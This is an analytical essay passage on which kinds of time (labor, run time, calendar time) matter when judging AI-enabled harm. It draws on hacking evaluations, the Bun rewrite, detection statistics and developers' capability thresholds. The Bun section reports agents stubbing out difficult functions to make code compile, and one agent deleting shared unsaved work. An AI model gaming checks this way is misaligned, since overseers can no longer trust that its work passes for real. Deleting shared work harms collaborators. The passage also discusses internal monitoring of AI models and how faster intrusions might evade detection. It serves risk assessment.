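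Other systems manage longer procedures. Chan and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that maintained cell cultures by itself, with results similar to people's. But success in one procedure doesn't show that a robot can do another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an automated laboratory can have well-connected instruments and still perform only a narrow range of movements. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a robot-control model that can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation, but calls the remaining gap to a system that people could trust with a real experiment "substantial". Real laboratories also have contamination, variable materials and equipment that slowly goes out of adjustment.

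Unexpected problems may be the hardest part to automate. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse, as saying that his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot that repeated the procedure flawlessly would have reached the same failure sooner. To find the cause, it would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Future AI systems may be better than people at this.

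Malina is probably right about delays that come from contractors, paperwork and office hours, and AI could remove many of them soon. Each cycle will still take at least as long as the growth does until someone changes the method. How soon a manual step is automated depends on how often people perform it and how much it varies, neither of which can be inferred from how long the step takes.

### Why a software horizon says little about manual work

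Hands-on time is the right unit for a laboratory step, but a horizon measured on software still doesn't apply to physical work, as the coffee-making example showed. This is partly because people at the bench use abilities that are barely reflected in how long they take. A person can unscrew a cap in a few seconds, so the task would count as extremely easy when measured by time horizon. But in September 2026, a robot that could do it in two different laboratories was still notable enough for a research paper.

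Automation can also raise an agent's predicted success without making the agent any better at laboratory work. In the coronavirus tests, a conventional machine took over the steps that were easiest to automate and reduced hands-on time from 83 minutes to 25. On the curve for the invented agent with an eight-hour horizon, that reduction raises predicted success from 82% to 93%. But the 25 minutes that remain may be harder for a robot, minute for minute, than the 58 that the machine removed.

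An agent can also direct a person instead of a robot. Success then depends on what the person can do, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that people's performance can fall far short of the model's own score on written questions. A novice may also need several attempts, each with its own growth time.

To measure a meaningful time horizon for manual work, researchers would have to time skilled people on a range of bench tasks, record active time separately from waiting, and test AI systems on the same tasks. They would need separate tests for an agent that controls a robot, one that advises a novice, and one that advises a trained technician, because each could have a different horizon.

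## How long do AI agents take, and what changes when many run at once?

An AI agent's run time is the elapsed time it takes to do a task, and the agent's time horizon doesn't determine it. An agent with a five-hour horizon may need twenty minutes or a whole night for a task that takes a person five hours.

According to METR, agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a working program in one go, where a person would revise it several times, and it has fewer things to look up. Many agents also produce code faster than an engineer can. METR doesn't publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the hosting company and the software that connects the model to its tools.

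METR's statement covers only successful runs. Failed runs can add a lot to the time an agent needs per success, as they did in the Crucible tests.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, show how much run time depends on the surrounding software. They had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer network, with the university's permission. Three of the agents used the same model, GPT-5:

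| Software around GPT-5 | Run time | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Under 20 minutes | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent | Just under 2 hours | 4 of 5 |
| ARTEMIS | 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted | 6 of 11 |

Codex and CyAgent stopped on their own, but Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS to keep going by having it summarize its progress, clear its memory and start a new session. It ran about 50 times as long as Codex but found only somewhat more, including weaknesses that took more technical skill to exploit.

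### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works per turn in real use. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

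METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, at almost five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 45 minutes, and a task may also take many turns. So it doesn't follow that Claude does five hours of work in 45 minutes, or that users trust it with only a small fraction of what it can do.

Turn length is hard to interpret even without that comparison. Turns get shorter when the model is faster or several agents divide the work, and longer when users make more ambitious requests. For example, Anthropic offers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast as the standard one, which would shorten turns without making the model more capable. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models.

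So a long run doesn't imply a long time horizon. An agent that starts a ten-hour computation with one command and then reads the result has run for ten hours, but a person could do the same with ten minutes of labor. An agent can also spend hours repeating a mistake. If a company announces that its agent worked for 30 hours without help, the relevant measure is how long a skilled person would have needed to achieve the same result.

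### When an agent waits for a person

Review and approval are labor for the person and waiting time for the agent. Anthropic's turn lengths don't include the wait for a person to answer Claude's question, because the turn ends when Claude asks it. That wait can be longer than the turn.

When Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In 12% of stops it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it wanted approval before acting. Suppose an agent has 40 minutes of work, in eight five-minute turns, and asks a question after each of the first seven. The user replies 15 minutes after each question, including two minutes spent answering it. The task then takes 145 minutes, with 14 minutes of human labor. An agent twice as fast would save only 20 of those 145 minutes. If the agent asks one of its questions at 17:00 on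 a Friday, the user may not reply until 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours later.

One person can also supervise only so many agents. If each agent needs a two-minute answer after every 30 minutes of work, a person who does nothing else can keep 16 agents busy. With 60 agents, each one works for half an hour and then waits an hour and a half for an answer, so the 60 agents get no more done than 16 would.

Users can avoid much of this waiting by letting the agent act without approval. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns rather than 5%, so many of them seem to watch the agent instead of approving each step. A reckless user could remove most of these waits.

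Better agents need human help less often, but this may save less labor than the drop in interventions suggests. In its note on the limitations of time horizons, METR points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. The time horizon doesn't include the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its output, so researchers would have to record these times to find out how much an agent speeds up a project.

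### Repeated attempts at one task

Someone with enough computing power can run the same agent on a task many times at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, this is 99.9%, so ten attempts at a task at the agent's 50% horizon would seem almost certain to produce at least one success.

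They usually can't, because the 50% is an average over many tasks. Of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, repeated attempts would help only with the third on which it had mixed results, not with the third it always failed. If the agent has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, the share of all tasks it solves at least once is:

| Attempts | If every task has a 50% chance | With the one-third split |
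|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

Two thirds isn't a strict limit. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all six runs more than half the time. Some of the tasks that look impossible might therefore be solved if the agent had fifty attempts. Others may require something the model can't do at all, no matter how many attempts it gets.

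The formula works better when *p* is the success rate on one particular task. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, four new attempts would give it a 76% chance of finishing at least once. But this assumes each attempt starts fresh, as in an exercise. In a real operation, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or use up materials, which would make the next one less likely to succeed.

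The user also has to recognize a success. In a hacking contest this is easy, because the flag is either right or wrong. But if an agent produces ten business plans, five of them good, a user who can't tell them apart has only a 50% chance of picking a good one. A user who can judge a plan in half an hour can find a good one, but may spend several hours checking.

Lin and colleagues found that agents are worse than professionals at telling whether they have succeeded. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were invalid, even though ARTEMIS has a component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Someone on the research team or the university's staff had to identify the invalid ones. A hundred parallel runs would produce far more findings to check.

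### Work that splits into independent pieces

Many agents can also work on different parts of a project at once. Suppose an archive wants to transcribe 10,000 handwritten pages, and each page takes a person half an hour. The total labor is 5,000 person-hours, or two and a half years for one full-time employee. An agent with a two-hour horizon for this kind of work has a predicted success rate of 77% on each page. If it takes six minutes per page, 500 copies of the agent can attempt all the pages in two hours.

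The project requires 2,500 times as much labor as the agent's time horizon, but the agent can still do most of it, because METR would count it as a half-hour task done 10,000 times. About 2,300 pages would have mistakes, so the archive would need a way to find them.

Some harmful projects can also be split into many short tasks. Writing a separate scam message to each of a million people, or searching thousands of programs for a simple flaw, takes an enormous amount of labor but doesn't require a long time horizon. For such projects, an assessor should compare the agent's horizon with the longest task that can't be divided, rather than with the total labor. Cost and computing power then limit the harm more than the agent's ability to manage a long task does.

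Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, recommends assuming that a group's ability to carry out many kinds of hacking, including breaking into networks and staying there, will soon depend on how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it can process over time, not on how many hackers it employs. He bases this on experiments in which agents wrote programs that exploit software flaws. That work is easy to divide because agents can try many approaches separately and test whether each one works. His conclusion is less certain for staying inside a network, where each action has to fit with what the attacker has already done.

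### Work whose parts depend on one another

The work in most large projects can be only partly divided among people. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project, usually from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it. A larger group also needs more coordination. Three people form three pairs who may need to talk to each other, ten form 45, and 64 form 2,016.

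AI agents avoid part of this overhead because a new copy can read a written guide in moments and needs no colleague to train it. But two agents can still change the same file at the same time, or make incompatible assumptions about a part that neither has finished.

Models of research speed often summarize these losses in a single exponent, *λ*, between 0 and 1. In these models, *N* researchers make progress *N*^*λ* times as fast as one. At *λ* = 1 the work divides perfectly, and at *λ* = 0 extra researchers add nothing. If a project would take one agent 800 hours and *λ* = 0.5, 64 agents would work eight times as fast and finish in 100 hours, instead of the 12.5 that perfect division would allow. They would use 6,400 agent-hours instead of 800. The search for the yeast's temperature limit had the same exponent, since testing up to four cultures at a time halved the elapsed time.

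The exponent describes an average over some range of team sizes. In the formula, adding a worker never slows the project, so the formula can't represent Brooks's law. It also has no minimum time, although a project can't finish faster than its longest chain of steps.

ARTEMIS gives a small example of work that divides only partly among agents. Its supervising model could start any number of sub-agents, but it ran an average of 2.82 at once and never more than eight. This may mean that it rarely identified more than a few things worth doing at the same time, though Lin and colleagues' design of the supervisor could also have kept the number low.

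### Porting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger example. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 Sumner, who created it, translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He used about 50 automated workflows, which ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and he was the only engineer supervising them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he isn't a neutral source.

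Much of the work consisted of loops with four agents. One wrote or repaired code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied their corrections. With 64 agents running, only 16 were making the original changes.

The translation was easy to divide among agents, because they could work on 1,448 files separately. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines per minute. At that rate, the million lines that Sumner eventually added would have taken 13 hours. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of the code worked at that point.

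The agents spent most of the remaining time making the pieces work together. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which took around 12 hours to fix, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. The tests came next. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. It took another day and a half for everything to pass on Linux, and longer on the other operating systems.

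The agents didn't need meetings, but they still lost work and time because they shared files and a machine. About two minutes into the main translation, one agent set aside unfinished changes in the shared code, another brought them back, and a third deleted all unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands they had used. Giving every agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so he made four copies with 16 agents on each. At times, a single slow search froze the disk for minutes.

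Sumner's account settles some of the project's times and leaves others open:

| Time | What we know |
|---|---|
| Calendar time until the new code replaced the old | 11 days |
| Calendar time until a finished release | More than 11 weeks from the start |
| Human labor with AI | Unknown; one engineer monitored the agents for most of the 11 days |
| Human labor without AI | Sumner's guess: three engineers for about a year, or 6,000 person-hours |
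| Total agent run time | Unknown; at most about 17,000 agent-hours if the peak was 64 agents |
| Time horizon required | Unknown |

The release took longer because the team kept testing. It fixed 19 errors that the translation had introduced and carried out 11 rounds of security review. Willison (2026) found on July 19 that the new version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic had been using it in Claude Code since June.

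Eleven days instead of a year is 33 times faster, but working in parallel and through the night could explain the whole saving in calendar time, even if each agent worked no faster than an engineer. If 64 agents had run day and night for 11 days, they would have used almost three times as many hours as Sumner's three engineers. The true total was lower, since 64 was the peak, but we can't tell from his account whether an agent did more or less per hour than a person.

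The project shows that one person with good tests can direct far more connected work than a single agent could reliably do alone. It doesn't show that Claude has a time horizon of 6,000 hours, because Sumner split the work into small pieces and stepped in when the process went wrong. For example, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones until he changed their instructions. He also already had a test suite with over a million checks, so the agents could tell when they had succeeded. The agents cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, so the short schedule depended partly on money.

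### How a larger budget changes the horizon

More computing power can also go into a single attempt. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, and raising the limit lets it work longer. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study of hacking tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, AI progress would take ten months to produce the same gain.

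Some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the larger budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, the researchers repeated only the runs that had failed. If so, every failed task got a second attempt as well as more tokens. As a rough estimate, assuming the average slope of METR's curve and independent attempts, a second attempt with the original budget would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 8.6 hours. The true effect is probably smaller because models fail some tasks every time, but the increase to 10.5 hours still doesn't measure the effect of the budget alone.

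*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a cleaner method. It determines which completed runs would still have succeeded if the agent had stopped after spending 80 cents, so the comparison doesn't involve a second attempt. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking contests, success increased with the budget, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Spending more did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work, in which agents investigate records of an attack.

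AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. When AISI raised its limit from 10 to 50 million tokens, agents solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains quickly become expensive. At the 50 million limit, though, an average run cost only around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

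Older models gained less from larger token budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found almost no benefit from allowing five million tokens instead of two and a half million. One model it tested reached the limit in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, but a higher limit hardly helped, apparently because the model was making no progress. So an agent that runs out of tokens wasn't necessarily close to a solution. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

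Irregular suggests judging a per-run budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if ten runs at $2 each produce one success, the cost per success is $20. If ten runs at $5 each produce four, it is $12.50. If ten runs at $20 each produce five, it is $40, because most of the additional money goes to runs that fail anyway. An attacker who can recognize a success would want the $5 budget, unless time mattered more than money.

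A horizon is therefore a result for one model with a particular token budget and particular software around it. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often on its tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under the limit but solved it every time without it. An assessor who compares a harmful plan with a published horizon assumes that the attacker would spend no more on each attempt than the evaluator did, which was around $10, and many attackers could afford more.

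## Which time matters for which judgement about danger?

People who ask how long a harmful project takes usually want to judge something more specific, such as whether an AI agent could do it or whether anyone would notice in time. Each judgement depends on a different kind of time. The last column shows the values for the yeast project without AI help.

| Judgement | Time that informs it | Yeast project |
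|---|---|---|
| Can an agent do the work? | Labor in the largest piece that people can't divide | 10 hours (the analysis code) |
| How much staff, money and secrecy does it need? | Total labor | 32 person-hours |
| How soon could the result follow access to a model? | Serial wall-clock time | 180 hours |
| How long do others have to notice and respond? | Calendar time | 221 hours |

### Whether an agent can do the work

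As in the archive example, the figure to compare with an agent's horizon is the largest piece of work that people can't divide, but what counts as one piece depends partly on the user. If the researcher in the yeast project can check each step before the next one starts, the largest piece is the ten hours of analysis code, and the invented agent with an eight-hour horizon has a predicted 45% chance of completing it. If nobody can check the design or the code until the final analysis, the piece is the whole 21-hour chain, and the predicted chance drops to 30%. So whether a plan is feasible can depend on whether the user recognizes good work.

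The judgement also depends on how often the agent has to succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. METR's figure for GPT-5 is much higher, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it is for a 50% chance of success. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, GPT-5's would be 23 to 34 minutes. Newer models can do more, but the gap between what they can do reliably and what they can do half the time remains. If an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences, even the 50% horizon may be too strict a test.

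### Staff, money and secrecy

Total labor determines how many people an attack needs, or how much AI the attackers have to pay for instead. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* classifies attackers by six attributes, including the size of their organization and their budget. The smallest category of organization has one to four people, and the largest has a hundred or more. For budgets, Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money.

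AI lets a small group pay for work that it would otherwise need more staff to do. The agents that translated Bun cost about $165,000 and did work that Sumner guessed would take 6,000 person-hours, which comes to roughly $27 for each hour of human labor replaced. At that price, $50,000 would pay for about 1,800 hours, almost a year of one programmer's work. Most projects would get less for the money, because agents are unusually well suited to translating code that has a good set of tests.

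Fewer people also means fewer who might give a project away. Suppose a company wants to keep a new phone secret until its launch, and everyone who works on it has an independent 5% chance of letting it slip. The chance that nobody does is 21% with 30 people and 90% with two. If agents did the work of the other 28, the secret would be much safer even if the launch came no sooner. A company that hosts the agents could still see what they were doing. But if the model has open weights, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use it.

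Labor per attempt also limits how often someone can try. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. If each attempt takes less labor, an attacker can make more attempts per year even when the elapsed time per attempt stays the same.

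For example, a builder spends 40 hours preparing each bid for a contract, and customers take eight weeks to decide. In a year of 2,000 working hours, the builder can submit 50 bids. If AI cuts the preparation to ten hours, the builder can submit 200. If one bid in ten succeeds, the builder wins 20 contracts a year instead of five, although customers still take eight weeks to decide. An assessor who looked only at how long a single bid takes would see a saving of less than four working days and miss the fourfold increase in contracts.

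Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. No single one of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts they consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities.

### How soon harm could follow access

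Serial wall-clock time is a pessimistic forecast because few projects have enough workers and work through every night, but an assessor needs it to say how much warning time a new model leaves.

However, the clock should start at the first step that requires the model, which may not be the first step of the project. Suppose the yeast researcher can do everything except write the analysis code, and a company releases a model that can write it. A researcher who hasn't started needs 180 hours. One who has already grown the yeast needs only 15 hours (ten for the code and five for the measurements and analysis), or less if the model is faster than a person. The five-day delivery gives no protection in the second case, because it has already happened.

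A user can also lose access to the model before the project ends. Zhang points out that the developer of a hosted model can update its filters, cut off a user or shut the model down, but can't recall published weights. Long waits in a project therefore give the developer of a hosted model time to discover the misuse and block the user. But blocking the user the next day doesn't hinder the project if they needed the model only for the six hours of design at the start.

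### How long others have to notice

Detection and response depend on calendar time. A project can attract attention on any day it exists, even when nobody is working on it, such as when a parcel arrives at the wrong address on a Saturday. Responding also takes calendar time, because investigators have office hours and need approvals. But detection is much more likely on some days than others. An experiment that exists only on paper is nearly invisible until someone orders materials, so the project's total calendar time is an upper limit on how long it is exposed.

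When agents act on their own, the response may have to come within minutes. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity by its own models during training and testing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, Codex finished its whole search in less than 20 minutes. Whether a response on this schedule is fast enough depends on the agent's run time, not on how long a person would have needed.

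### Planning periods and time before detection

Zhang uses "time horizon" to mean the planning period, and sorts attackers into five tiers, from those who act within 24 hours to those who spend six months or more. The scale separates operations of less than a day from those of up to a week because AI might shorten attacks that used to take longer. Two sets of data helped set the boundaries.

The data on physical attacks come from the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates, and these may not be typical. Of the 272, about 5% involved less than a day of planning, and 98% ended within three years. A quarter took up to 20 days, half up to 95 days and three quarters up to 285 days. Zhang also describes 20 to 95 days as the interquartile range, but by these figures the middle half of the cases runs from 20 to 285 days.

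For hacking, Zhang uses the 2026 edition of a yearly report by Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins. The report gives the "dwell time", or how long an intruder is inside a network before someone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days.

Zhang cautions that the two sources cover different phases. The terrorism data measure preparation before an attack, while the hacking data start once the intruder is inside, so the comparison doesn't show that hackers are about seven times as fast as terrorists. Investigators of a hack often find few traces of what happened before the intruder got in, whereas researchers can reconstruct the preparation for a physical attack from court records, camera footage and bank transactions. Zhang treats both sets of data as rough proxies for the planning period.

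Neither figure is comparable with an AI agent's horizon, because a planning period includes time the planner spends at a job, asleep or hesitating. Someone might plan a surprise party over 95 days but spend only ten hours on it. An assessor who converts the 95 days into full-time work gets about 520 hours, which gives the invented agent a predicted 3% chance of success instead of the 45% predicted for ten hours.

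Dwell time also depends on the defenders. If companies install better alarms and the median falls from 14 days to seven, breaking in has not become any easier, but a reader who compared dwell time with an agent's time horizon would think that AI had come one doubling closer to being able to do it. Dwell time doesn't measure how long the attack took either, because an intruder may finish in two days and remain undetected for months.

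### Does a shorter operation escape detection?

It's tempting to use the 14 days to calculate how much an attacker gains by working faster. The simplest model assumes that an intruder has the same chance of detection every day. With a median of 14 days, the chance of remaining undetected after *t* days is

2^(−*t* ÷ 14),

which corresponds to a daily chance of detection of just under 5%. An intruder would then have an 86% chance of remaining undetected for 3 days and a 23% chance for 30 days. Cutting an operation from 30 days to 3 would almost quadruple the chance of finishing unnoticed.

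This model has the right median but doesn't fit Mandiant's data well. The last column shows an alternative in which half of the intrusions have a median of 3.5 days and the other half have a median of 90 days.

| Time before detection | Mandiant's data for 2025 | Same chance every day | Mix of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 42% | 29% | 40% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 27% | 23% | 28% |
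| More than 6 months | 12% | 0.01% | 12% |

The simple model predicts too few quick detections and almost no very slow ones. A likely reason is that some intrusions are easier to spot than others. Those that survive the first weeks tend to be the harder ones, so the daily chance of detection falls over time. Some intrusions may also end early because the intruder wants to be noticed, for example to demand a ransom.

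The mix of two groups fits much better and has a median of about 12 days. It gives a 76% chance of remaining undetected for 3 days and a 40% chance for 30 days, so a 3-day operation would be slightly less than twice as likely to escape notice as a 30-day one. The fit doesn't prove that there are two groups, because I chose the numbers to match the data, and other combinations would also match.

 

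Both models also assume that detection depends on the number of days, but it may depend more on what the intruder does. If each action carries a fixed risk, an agent that performs the same actions in 3 days instead of 30 is no less likely to be detected, and its burst of activity might even stand out more. Speed could therefore provide anything from no benefit to a much better chance of escaping notice. Mandiant's figures can't narrow this range, partly because they cover only intrusions that someone eventually found.

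A faster operation leaves defenders less time to respond, however speed affects the chance of detection. Defenders who notice a 30-day operation on its third day have 27 days left to stop it, whereas a 3-day operation is almost over by then.

### How developers and evaluators word their thresholds

Some AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would develop the framework further, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still includes tests for the High level of self-improvement.

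The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts the Critical level with a lower threshold at Anthropic, and proposes a third one based on METR's horizons. The thresholds count different things:

| Threshold | Wording, in brief | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Labor |
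| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months (or a superhuman research agent) | Elapsed time |
| Anthropic | A twofold acceleration of research | Elapsed time, if it refers to the pace of progress |
| METR's suggestion for catastrophic harm | A horizon of one month | Labor in one task |
| The forum post's proposal | A METR horizon of two months, at a 50% chance of success | Labor in one task |

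Elapsed time is a suitable measure for OpenAI's Critical level, because the reason OpenAI gives for that level is that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify them. Its example of the speedup is a new generation of models in four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. If safety testing took six weeks, a new generation every four weeks would outpace it, however much labor went into the research.

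Suppose those 20 weeks consisted of 12 weeks of research work and 8 weeks of training runs, all in sequence. If AI made the research work five times as fast, a generation would take 10.4 weeks, which is less than a twofold acceleration. Even if the research work took no time, the training runs would take eight weeks, twice as long as the Critical level allows. A reader who took "a fifth of the time" to mean a fifth of the labor would think that the company had reached the Critical level when it was still far from it. A reader who took Anthropic's threshold, a twofold acceleration of progress, to mean twice the output per researcher would make the same mistake, because the research work would have to go six times as fast to reach it.

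Reading the High level as elapsed time is a different error. Giving every researcher an assistant adds a lot of labor, but the next model arrives sooner only if that labor shortens the longest chain of steps.

The forum post objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or "several months", and that the Critical level is too permissive. The vague duration matters because, at five times the pace of 2024, three months of confirmation would contain 15 months' worth of progress, and six months would contain 30 months' worth.

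The post's own proposal is easier for outsiders to check if METR has enough long tasks, but its unit needs a definition too. Two months are 334 hours by METR's convention and 1,460 hours on the calendar. If horizons start at 16 hours and double every four months, they would reach 334 hours in about a year and a half and 1,460 hours in more than two years. A horizon also doesn't measure how fast research is moving. Many copies of a short-horizon agent could speed up a company's experiments, and an agent with a two-month horizon might still spend most of its time waiting for training runs.

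OpenAI's biological, chemical and cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a duration. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model at this level. A model would qualify whether it needed a night or a month per flaw. That is reasonable for deciding whether a dangerous ability exists, but the people who have to repair the flaws also need to know how fast new ones will appear. The framework covers only harms that people feel immediately or can't remedy, so most of the useful response has to happen before the harm, and the time available for it should be estimated separately.

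A newer proposal relies even less on time. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants the industry to agree on capability limits, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Even if the values were comparable, an assessor could not learn from them how long a harmful project takes or how much labor it needs, so the other evaluations would have to measure that.

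### Is labor enough on its own?

For projects that consist entirely of computer work, labor is nearly the only time worth estimating, because AI removes most of the other limits. Agents don't sleep, a reckless user can let them act without approval, and they can replace contractors who take days to reply. Writing scam messages, for example, involves hardly any waiting, so the elapsed time depends mostly on the amount of work, the speed of the agents and how many of them run at once.

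Waits that don't depend on the worker remain when the work gets faster, and they make up a growing share of the project. In the yeast project, delivery and growth take 92% of the serial wall-clock time with a human researcher and 99% with a worker ten times as fast. Labor therefore becomes a worse guide to duration as AI improves. If AI finds a method that avoids one of the waits, the assessor should list the new method's steps and recalculate the times, rather than assume that every wait has disappeared.

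### Does physical waiting make AI's speed irrelevant?

Saving labor can matter even when waiting determines how long a project takes. Suppose a frost forecast needs twelve weeks of temperature readings. Cutting the programming from 40 hours to four hardly matters to a grower who already has a programmer. But a grower who can't program and can't afford to hire anyone would never have had a forecast, and with AI that person can have one in twelve weeks. If a hundred such growers install their sensors on the same day, all hundred can have forecasts twelve weeks later. In the terms of Murray and colleagues, the number of people who try has increased, although no single project has become faster.

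This effect is less certain for manual work, because language models gave novices no clear advantage on the core laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Trained people may gain more, because fewer failed experiments mean less waiting.

Slow physical steps give defenders more time to respond, but only if the steps leave visible signs and someone is looking for them. If nobody checks, a step that takes twelve weeks is no safer than one that takes a day.
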